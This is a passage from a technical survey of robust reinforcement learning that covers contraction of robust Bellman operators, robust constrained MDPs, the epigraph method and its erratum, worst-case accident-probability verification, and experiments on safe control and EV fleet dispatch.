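$$\|x\|_{\text{ext}} = \sup_{k\ge 0}\;\sup_{F_1,\ldots,F_k}\;\alpha^{-k}\,\|F_k\cdots F_1x\|_2 ,$$

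where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length. This supremum is finite if $\alpha$ exceeds the joint spectral radius of the matrices, which is the fastest long-run growth rate that their products can achieve in any order. The construction therefore works only if that rate is below 1.

A Q table has an entry for each action, so the final step reads it along a deterministic policy, $Q^\pi(s) = Q(s,\pi(s))$, and takes the worst policy:

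$$\|Q\|_H = \sup_{\pi,\,F}\|F\,Q^\pi\|_{\text{ext}} + \xi\,\sup_\pi\,\inf_k\,\|Q^\pi - k\|_{\text{ext}}, \qquad 0<\xi<1-\alpha .$$

The second term ensures that only constant tables have size zero. In this semi-norm, the best-action robust operator is a contraction with modulus $\alpha+\xi$.

To prove this, Xu and colleagues show that, along any deterministic policy, the difference between two outputs equals one allowed kernel applied to the difference between the two best-action value tables. At each state, the output difference lies between the smallest and largest averages of the value difference that the ambiguity set permits. Because the set is convex, it contains a row whose average equals the output difference, and because it is rectangular, the rows for all states can be combined into one allowed kernel. The discounted sup-norm proof needed neither convexity nor rectangularity.

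### What the ergodicity assumptions exclude

For Q-learning, the nominal process must be irreducible and aperiodic under every deterministic policy. Xu and colleagues also assume a uniform overlap, meaning that there are a number of steps $m$, a constant $\omega > 0$ and a distribution $\nu$ such that, from every state and under every sequence of deterministic policies, each state's probability after $m$ steps is at least $\omega$ times its probability under $\nu$. A small chance of a random reset at every step is enough to satisfy the overlap assumption.

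The ambiguity set must then preserve this overlap. Contamination sets do so for every $R$ below 1, because they keep a share $1-R$ of the nominal row. For total variation, the radius must be below $\omega/(2m)$, where $\omega$ is the overlap after $m$ steps, and also below a second limit that keeps every kernel irreducible and aperiodic. If 20 steps produce an overlap of 0.1, the radius must be below 0.0025. For Wasserstein balls, both limits are multiplied by the smallest distance between two states.

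These limits are sufficient but not necessary. In the two-state process, the theorem covers total-variation radii below 0.05. At a radius of 0.1, the ambiguity set includes a kernel that never leaves the Safe state, so irreducibility fails. Even so, each application of the robust Bellman operator multiplies the span of the difference between two value functions by at most 0.6.

Excluding permanent damage is more serious for safety. If a wrecked robot stays wrecked, its process is not irreducible. Average cost is also a poor measure then, since a policy that wrecks the robot within an hour has the same long-run average as one that wrecks it after ten years. Adding a repair that returns the robot to service can restore irreducibility, but only if the robot can actually be repaired.

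### Evaluation and Q-learning

Checking an average-cost budget requires evaluating a fixed policy. Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal do this in two phases with a simulator. The first phase moves the relative value of every state towards a sampled robust target, then subtracts the value of one fixed *anchor* state from each to stop the values from drifting. The second phase keeps the values fixed and estimates $g$ as the average gap between the robust target and the current value. In the two-state example, stopping the first phase at $h = (0, 1.56)$ leaves gaps of 0.312 and 0.376. Their mean, 0.344, is close to the true $g$ of 0.333.

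For total-variation and Wasserstein sets, the targets are estimated using multilevel Monte Carlo with a cap on the level. With levels from 0 to 10, an estimate has the same mean as a plug-in estimate from 2,048 samples but uses 12 samples on average. The cap leaves a small bias, which shrinks exponentially as the cap rises.

The Q-learning algorithm of Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal updates every state-action pair at each iteration and subtracts the entry of one anchor pair. With step sizes proportional to $1/t$ at iteration $t$, it reaches an error of $\epsilon$ with about $SA/\epsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the process. The proof follows a method that Chen and Maguluri survey. The squared semi-norm is not differentiable everywhere, so the proof bounds the error using a smooth function that stays within a constant factor of it. On average, each update shrinks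 this function, apart from small errors due to noise and bias.

Estimating the robust Q function of a fixed policy takes about $SA/\epsilon^2$ samples with contamination sets and $(SA)^2/\epsilon^2$ with the other two. The constants are the same for all policies, so the bound still applies when a learner keeps changing its policy. This result assumes that the nominal process is irreducible and aperiodic under every policy, including randomised ones, which constrained problems may need.

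The constants can be large when the process mixes slowly. With an overlap of 0.1 after 20 steps and $R = 0.1$, the bound on the joint spectral radius for a contamination set is 0.9994. The guaranteed contraction is about as weak as that of a discounted problem with an effective horizon of more than 1,600 steps. The algorithms also need a simulator that can start from any state-action pair. Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal note that extending the Q-learning rate to algorithms that update only visited pairs would require further arguments about coverage and the dependence between successive samples.

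## Safety constraints under worst-case transitions: guarantees and experiments

A robust Q function gives the worst-case cost of a policy that somebody has already chosen. Safe reinforcement learning also has to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible while its worst-case cost stays within the budget. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, named this problem the robust constrained Markov decision process. With a reward to maximise in place of their objective cost, it is

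$$\max_\pi \; \inf_{p\in\mathcal{U}} J_{p,r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{p\in\mathcal{U}} J_{p,c}(\pi) \le B,$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is an ambiguity set of kernels, and $J_{p,r}$ and $J_{p,c}$ are the expected discounted reward and cost under the kernel $p$. Reward and cost each have their own robust Bellman operator and their own worst kernel.

Queeney and Benosman improve the policy by using their robust Q functions in CRPO, an existing algorithm that averages the cost Q function over a batch of stored states at each update. If the average is within the budget, the update changes the policy to raise the reward Q function, and otherwise to lower the cost Q function.

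Russel and colleagues size the ambiguity set from data. With $n$ samples of each row, $S$ states and $A$ actions, they allow rows whose absolute differences from the estimated row add up to at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{S A\, 2^S}{\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ bounds the probability that some true row lies outside the set. For the two-state process with 100 samples per state and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 0.319, or a total-variation radius of 0.159. The policy exhausts its budget of 2 at a radius of 0.042, so certifying it would take about 1,420 samples per state, even if the estimated rows came out exactly right. In their own experiment, Russel and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.9 and call it a confidence parameter. In the formula, that value allows a failure probability of up to 90 percent.

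### One adversary or two

A tempting shortcut is to subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and let a single adversary choose the worst kernel for the difference. For a fixed $\lambda$, the problem then has only one reward, $r - \lambda c$, and the best-action robust operator can solve it. But this adversary is never more cautious than two separate ones. For every kernel $p$ in the set,

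$$J_{p,r}(\pi) - \lambda J_{p,c}(\pi) \;\ge\; \inf_{q\in\mathcal{U}} J_{q,r}(\pi) - \lambda \sup_{q\in\mathcal{U}} J_{q,c}(\pi),$$

because the reward under $p$ is at least the lowest reward and the cost under $p$ is at most the highest cost. The right-hand side does not depend on $p$, so the inequality still holds after taking the infimum over $p$ on the left.

The gap can be large, as in the two-state process started from Safe with a total-variation radius of 0.1. If each step in Unsafe again brings both a reward and a cost of 1, reward and cost are equal under every kernel and range from 0 to 2.8125.

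| $\lambda$ | One adversary | Two adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.406 |
| 1 | 0 | −2.813 |
| 2 | −2.813 | −5.625 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the single adversary does the most harm by keeping the robot in Safe, where it earns nothing. The cost under that kernel is zero, so a designer who inspected it would see no danger. At $\lambda = 1$, every kernel gives the same value and the adversary has no effect. At $\lambda = 2$, the adversary chooses the dangerous kernel. In general, the gap is at most the reward under the worst kernel for cost minus the lowest reward, however large $\lambda$ is. A large penalty therefore makes the single adversary concentrate on safety, but nobody knows in advance how large it has to be.

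Russel and colleagues begin with separate worst-case kernels for reward and cost, then merge them. They argue that reward and cost actually come from the same trajectory, so the algorithm may use whichever kernel matters more to the designer. However, the budget has to hold in every possible environment, because nobody knows which one the robot will face. Their published algorithm selects a kernel using the objective alone, then adjusts $\lambda$ using the safety cost observed under that kernel. In the example above, Safe has zero cost under the worst kernel for reward, so $\lambda$ would fall to zero even though the worst-case cost was 2.8125.

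If a policy satisfies the constraint in the two-adversary version, then in every environment in the set its cost is at most $B$ and its reward is at least the robust reward. This holds even though no single kernel produces both worst values, which can make the two-adversary version look too pessimistic.

### Why no single Bellman equation finds the best policy

The contraction property is enough to evaluate a given policy, but not to find the best policy within the budget. Dynamic programming relies on choosing the best action in each state separately, but a budget links these choices because a lower cost in one state can leave room for a higher-cost action with more reward in another.

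The machine with two speeds has this difficulty even with a single kernel. Running fast earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the best policy within the budget runs fast with probability 0.2. The combined reward for running fast is $1 - \lambda$, so the best-action operator always selects the fast speed if $\lambda$ is below 1 and never does if $\lambda$ is above 1. At $\lambda = 1$, all policies tie, including those that exceed the budget.

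In ordinary constrained problems, reward and cost are both linear in the discounted frequencies with which the policy visits each state and action, so linear programming can find the best policy. The problem is no longer convex when the worst-case transition kernel depends on the policy, as Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) explain in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*.

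That leaves Lagrangian methods, used by Russel and colleagues, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), and Wang, Miao and Zou (2022). These methods alternate between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and raising $\lambda$ when the cost exceeds the budget. This reverses the order of the original problem, in which the penalty is chosen after the policy. For a single kernel, both orders give the same optimal value, a property called strong duality. With separate worst kernels, the usual proof fails because the weighted sum no longer describes one process with one combined cost. Kitamura and colleagues find no satisfactory proof for the robust case in earlier work. Russel and colleagues say that standard techniques would show convergence to a local saddle point, but do not give the proof.

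Even with the right $\lambda$, improving the policy step by step can fail. Suppose a robot starts in a hall or a workshop with equal probability. In the hall it can enter the workshop or wait, and in the workshop it can work or idle. There are two possible kernels:

- On a busy day, waiting or idling makes the delivery late, entering leads to the workshop, and working completes the job.
- On a slippery day, working always causes a collision and entering causes one with probability 0.2. Nothing is ever late.

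A late delivery has an objective cost of 1, a collision has a safety cost of 1, and either one ends the run. The busy day is always worst for lateness and the slippery day is always worst for collisions. Let $x$ be the probability of entering and $y$ the probability of working. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1.2$, the sum to be minimised is

$$L(x,y) = 0.45\,\big(2 + 0.14x + 0.2y - 0.9xy\big).$$

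If the robot always waits and idles, $L$ is 0.9, and a small increase in $x$, $y$ or both raises $L$. If the robot always enters and works, $L$ is only 0.648. A gradient method that starts near the wait-and-idle policy stays there, because entering is useful only if the robot then works, and working looks too risky while the robot rarely enters.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that for every discount factor $\gamma$, there is a problem with only two kernels in which a policy is better than all its neighbours but at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$ worse than the best policy. This bound is about 1.69 at $\gamma = 0.9$. For a suitable budget, such a policy exists at the optimal $\lambda$.

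### The epigraph method and its erratum

To avoid adding conflicting gradients, Kitamura and colleagues use the *epigraph form*. Let $f(\pi)$ be the worst-case objective cost and $h(\pi)$ the amount by which the worst-case safety cost exceeds the budget. The method looks for the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\min_\pi\; \max\{\,f(\pi) - t,\; h(\pi)\,\} \le 0.$$

An outer loop searches for $t$ by bisection, and an inner loop changes the policy to reduce the larger of the two terms. Each inner step follows only that term's gradient, so the two gradients cannot cancel. In the hall and workshop, with a budget of 0.54 and $t = 0$, lateness is the larger term until the robot always enters and works, so the method escapes the trap.

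The paper originally claimed that this algorithm always finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, using about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ robust policy evaluations, but an erratum withdraws the claim. The proof replaced a set $\mathcal{Y}$ with its convex hull inside a minimum over $y$ of a maximum over $x$, which can change the result. For example, if $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, the minimum over $y$ of the maximum of $xy$ is 1 when $y$ must be −1 or 1, but 0 when $y$ can also take the values in between.

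According to the erratum, later work by the same group shows that robust problems can have several local minima, and that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained problem is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can solve every instance. The constrained problem is NP-hard even when the worst row can be chosen independently at each state-action pair, a case that is easy without a budget.

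A learner can still use a suboptimal policy, because checking whether it meets the budget requires only evaluating it, which the contraction makes tractable. If the search gets stuck, the user loses reward, but a correct evaluation still shows whether the policy is safe.

### What a met robust budget guarantees

If a policy's exact robust cost, averaged over the starting states, is at most $B$, then its expected discounted cost is at most $B$ under every kernel in the set. To prove this, let $Q_p$ be the policy's cost Q function under a kernel $p$ in the set. Applying the robust operator $\mathcal{T}$ once gives $\mathcal{T}Q_p \ge Q_p$, since the worst row costs at least as much as the row of $p$. Because $\mathcal{T}$ is monotone, further applications never lower the values. The values converge to the robust Q function, which is therefore at least $Q_p$.

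This argument does not need rectangularity. In the earlier pair of kernels, the probabilities of moving to Unsafe from Safe and from Unsafe are 0.2 and 0.5 under one kernel, and 0.1 and 0.6 under the other. The policy's costs from Safe are 2.466 and 1.636 respectively, but the robust fixed point at Safe is 2.8125. With a budget of 2.6, the test therefore rejects the policy even though its cost is within budget under both kernels. The test cannot accept a policy that exceeds the budget under one of them.

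For a rectangular uncertainty set, the guarantee also covers kernels that change from step to step, because the worst case over these kernels is the same as the worst case over fixed ones. Hwang and Hong (2023) recall this known result in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

*Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021) constrains the expected total cost under each kernel in the set, so its stated aim of satisfying the constraints "in all possible situations" is easy to read as a stronger guarantee. Individual runs can still exceed the budget, as they can under an ordinary expected-cost constraint. If costs are non-negative, Markov's inequality limits how often this happens. With a budget of 2, the probability that a run's total cost is 5 or more is at most 0.4 under every kernel in the set.

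A budget does not rule out any particular state either. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that always crashes at step 44, with a cost of 1 and no other costs, has a discounted cost just under 0.01 and so meets a budget of 0.01.

The guarantee doesn't cover kernels outside the set, and using a learned cost function weakens it for kernels inside the set. If the learned value could be wrong by up to 0.3, it must be at most $B - 0.3$ for the policy to pass. For a deep network, a bound on this error is usually unknown.

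The average must also be taken over the states where the robot starts, but CRPO averages over stored states, which may differ. In the two-state process at radius 0.1, suppose five-sixths of the stored states are Safe. The average robust cost is then 3.07, which meets a budget of 3.5, but a robot that always starts in Unsafe has a robust cost of 4.375, which exceeds it.

### Verifying the probability of an accident

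The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state measures the risk of an accident more directly than discounted cost does. Mazumdar, Hou and Wisniewski (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, divide the states into goal states, unsafe states and all others. A run ends when it reaches a goal or an unsafe state. The *safety function* $S(x)$ is the probability that a run from $x$ reaches an unsafe state before a goal, and a policy is safe if this probability is at most a chosen threshold.

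Their robust safety function is the highest such probability over an order-1 Wasserstein ball around each nominal row. Because a probability is the expectation of a variable that equals 1 or 0, the safety function has the form of a cost value. For a fixed policy, write $D$ for the unsafe states, $H$ for the states where the run continues and $\mathcal{U}_x$ for the allowed next-state distributions from $x$. The equation is then

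$$S(x) = \sup_{q\in\mathcal{U}_x}\Big[\,q(D) + \sum_{y\in H} q(y)\,S(y)\Big].$$

Mazumdar and colleagues bound the robust safety function from above by a robust Q function. They update the Q function repeatedly, using Wasserstein duality to turn each update into a finite convex program. The method needs the nominal kernel, so it suits a designer who already has a model.

For example, suppose a robot in a corridor reaches its goal with probability 0.3 at each step, crashes with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays in the corridor. The nominal probability of crashing first is $0.01/0.31$, or 3.2 percent. If Goal, Corridor and Crash lie in that order on a line, one unit apart, and the Wasserstein radius is 0.01, the worst case moves 0.01 of probability from Corridor to Crash. The probability of crashing first then rises to $0.02/0.32$, or 6.25 percent.

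With a cost of 1 for a crash and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robust discounted cost is only 0.046, because later crashes count for less. The safety function counts every crash equally, but its equation has no discount factor, so the usual contraction argument does not apply. In this example, applying the operator repeatedly still converges, because the robot stays in the corridor with probability at most 0.70 and each application multiplies the error by at most 0.70. At a radius of 0.31, the set would include a kernel that never leaves the corridor, and this argument would fail.

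A verified policy may still achieve low reward, since the safety function does not account for reward. A designer could use the safety function to check a policy found by another method.

### Experiments that measured safety

Russel and colleagues tested their algorithm on an inventory problem. The ordinary method had a slightly higher expected return than either robust method, and the robust method with a constraint had a higher one than the robust method without. They reported returns but no constraint costs, so the experiment does not show whether the policies were safe.

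Queeney and Benosman measured safety on five simulated control tasks from the Real-World RL Suite. In one task a cart swings up a pole, and in the others a two-legged or four-legged robot walks or runs. A step is unsafe if the cart leaves its permitted range, a joint of the two-legged robot moves too fast, or a joint of the four-legged robot bends too far. Each episode has 1,000 steps, with a budget of 100 unsafe ones. They trained each method for a million steps with five random seeds, then tested each policy in altered environments, with ten runs in each.

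Each alteration changed one physical property. Pole length varied by up to 25 percent, the density of the four-legged robot's torso by up to 50 percent, and the length of the two-legged robot's torso from 0.1 to 0.5 (it was 0.3 in training). The table gives average reward and cost relative to standard safe learning.

| Method | Within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
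| Perturbed transitions, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Perturbed transitions, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, tested property | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, another property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Most of the improvement comes from the perturbed transitions. Averaging over them without risk aversion raises the share of policies within budget by 23 percentage points, and the Wang transform adds another 6. The transform also reduces cost from 0.67 to 0.51, so it affects the size of the costs more than the share of policies within budget.

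Domain randomisation works well only if the designer guesses which property will change. The version that scored 76 percent trained on the middle half of the test range. The version that scored 55 percent varied pole mass or floor friction in training, while the tests changed length or density. Queeney and Benosman's method did not require the designer to guess.

Adversarial training had the best overall safety figures by a small margin, although the Wang transform was safer in three of the five tasks, all but the two four-legged ones. During adversarial training, a second, cost-maximising policy takes control 5 percent of the time, which is harmless in a simulator but could damage a physical robot.

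These tests do not check the theorem directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so every policy would satisfy a discounted budget of 100. The reported violations must therefore refer to undiscounted cost over an episode. Queeney and Benosman also do not show that the altered environments lie inside the assumed set. That set allows each coordinate of an observed movement to be stretched or shrunk by up to 20 percent, and it is unclear which pole lengths this covers. The results, with 80 percent of cases within budget and 20 percent over, therefore neither confirm nor contradict the guarantee.

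In two running tasks, Queeney and Benosman varied the average perturbation size from 5 to 20 percent. Larger perturbations kept more policies within the budget but lowered reward. They chose 10 percent because it improved safety without lowering reward much.

Earlier work by Mankowitz and colleagues on robust constrained control also uses deep networks. According to Queeney and Benosman, this line of work approximates the worst case by training in several simulators with different physical parameters. The method therefore needs a simulator with adjustable parameters, and its worst case covers only the parameters that the designer chose to vary.

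### Experiments that measured only reward

Many deep robust methods have no separate safety cost. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a fixed dataset and a Kullback-Leibler ambiguity set. The dataset usually contains only one next state for each state and action, which is too few for a Kullback-Leibler target, so the method trains a generative model of the transitions and draws several next states from it. A second network estimates the dual variable for all states and actions at once. In pendulum tests, training this way took less than 2 percent of the time needed when solving for each dual variable separately, and the policies were about as robust.

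The experiments covered five standard control tasks, with rewards averaged over 50 episodes. With a pendulum 20 percent longer or shorter, the method scored 35 percent better than the same algorithm without robustness. In a lunar landing task with engine power altered by 20 percent, its reward was about 240, while every other method scored below 180. The largest reported advantage, a reward 9.8 times higher than the ordinary method's, comes from the same task with engine power reduced by 30 percent, but a ratio that large depends heavily on how low the ordinary method's reward was.

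None of these tests has a safety budget, and some changes are outside the assumed set. The pendulum's motion is deterministic, so a longer pendulum moves to a next state that has zero probability under the nominal kernel, and every Kullback-Leibler ball around that kernel excludes such a transition. The generative model adds some spread to the next states, which may explain why the method helps anyway. Other tests add noise to the robot's observations, which does not change the transition kernel.

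Hwang and Hong deal with the opposite problem, the impossible jumps that a contamination set includes. They allow the contaminated probability to go only to neighbouring states, meaning those that some action can reach in one step under the nominal kernel. If $\mathcal{N}_s$ is the set of neighbours of $s$, the operator for cost is

$$c(s,a) + \gamma\Big[(1-R)\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') + R\max_{s'\in\mathcal{N}_s} V(s')\Big].$$

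This operator remains a contraction. In the earlier example with a Wreck state that training never reached, Wreck is not a neighbour of Safe or Unsafe, so the robust cost from Safe falls from 5.37 to 2.53. The lower estimate is an improvement only if the robot cannot reach Wreck from there; otherwise it is a dangerous mistake. For continuous states, Hwang and Hong train a second, pessimistic agent to find the worst neighbour. They report higher rewards than standard and earlier robust methods in altered environments, but do not test a separate safety constraint.

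### Limits that hold at every step

Some safety limits can be enforced without a robust Q function. In *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) control a simulated fleet of 1,000 electric taxis in New York. The taxis share a power line that can deliver 7,000 kilowatts. Total charging power depends only on the actions chosen now, so a program can check it before the actions are carried out. At each step, an optimiser replaces the policy's proposed actions with nearby ones that respect the limits on power, charging ports and batteries.

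Here the robust Bellman update instead protects profit against changes in demand and travel times. It uses a Wasserstein ball in which shifting demand between neighbouring areas counts as a smaller change than shifting it between distant ones. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction when the penalty for moving away from the observed demand is fixed, but their algorithm adjusts this penalty during training.

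| Version | Net profit |
|---|---|
| Full method | $1.22 million |
| Without the robust update | $1.18 million |
| Robust update with an ordinary distance | $1.14 million |
| Without the optimiser | $0.66 million |

The robust update adds about 3 percent to profit, but only when the distance reflects the layout of the city. With an ordinary distance, the robust version earns less than the non-robust version. The optimiser has a much larger effect on both profit and safety. Peak charging power was 6,999 kilowatts with the optimiser, while a standard learning method with neither the optimiser nor the robust update reached 14,465 kilowatts, more than twice the limit.

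Nguyen and colleagues measured a safety limit, but their result is not evidence that robust Q functions provide safety, because the optimiser enforces the limit whatever the demand. After 24 days of training, they tested the learner on seven days of taxi trips it had not seen, but they do not show that demand on those days lies inside the assumed Wasserstein ball. Such an optimiser also cannot replace a robust cost estimate when the harm depends on what happens after a permitted action is chosen, as with a robot that may slip.
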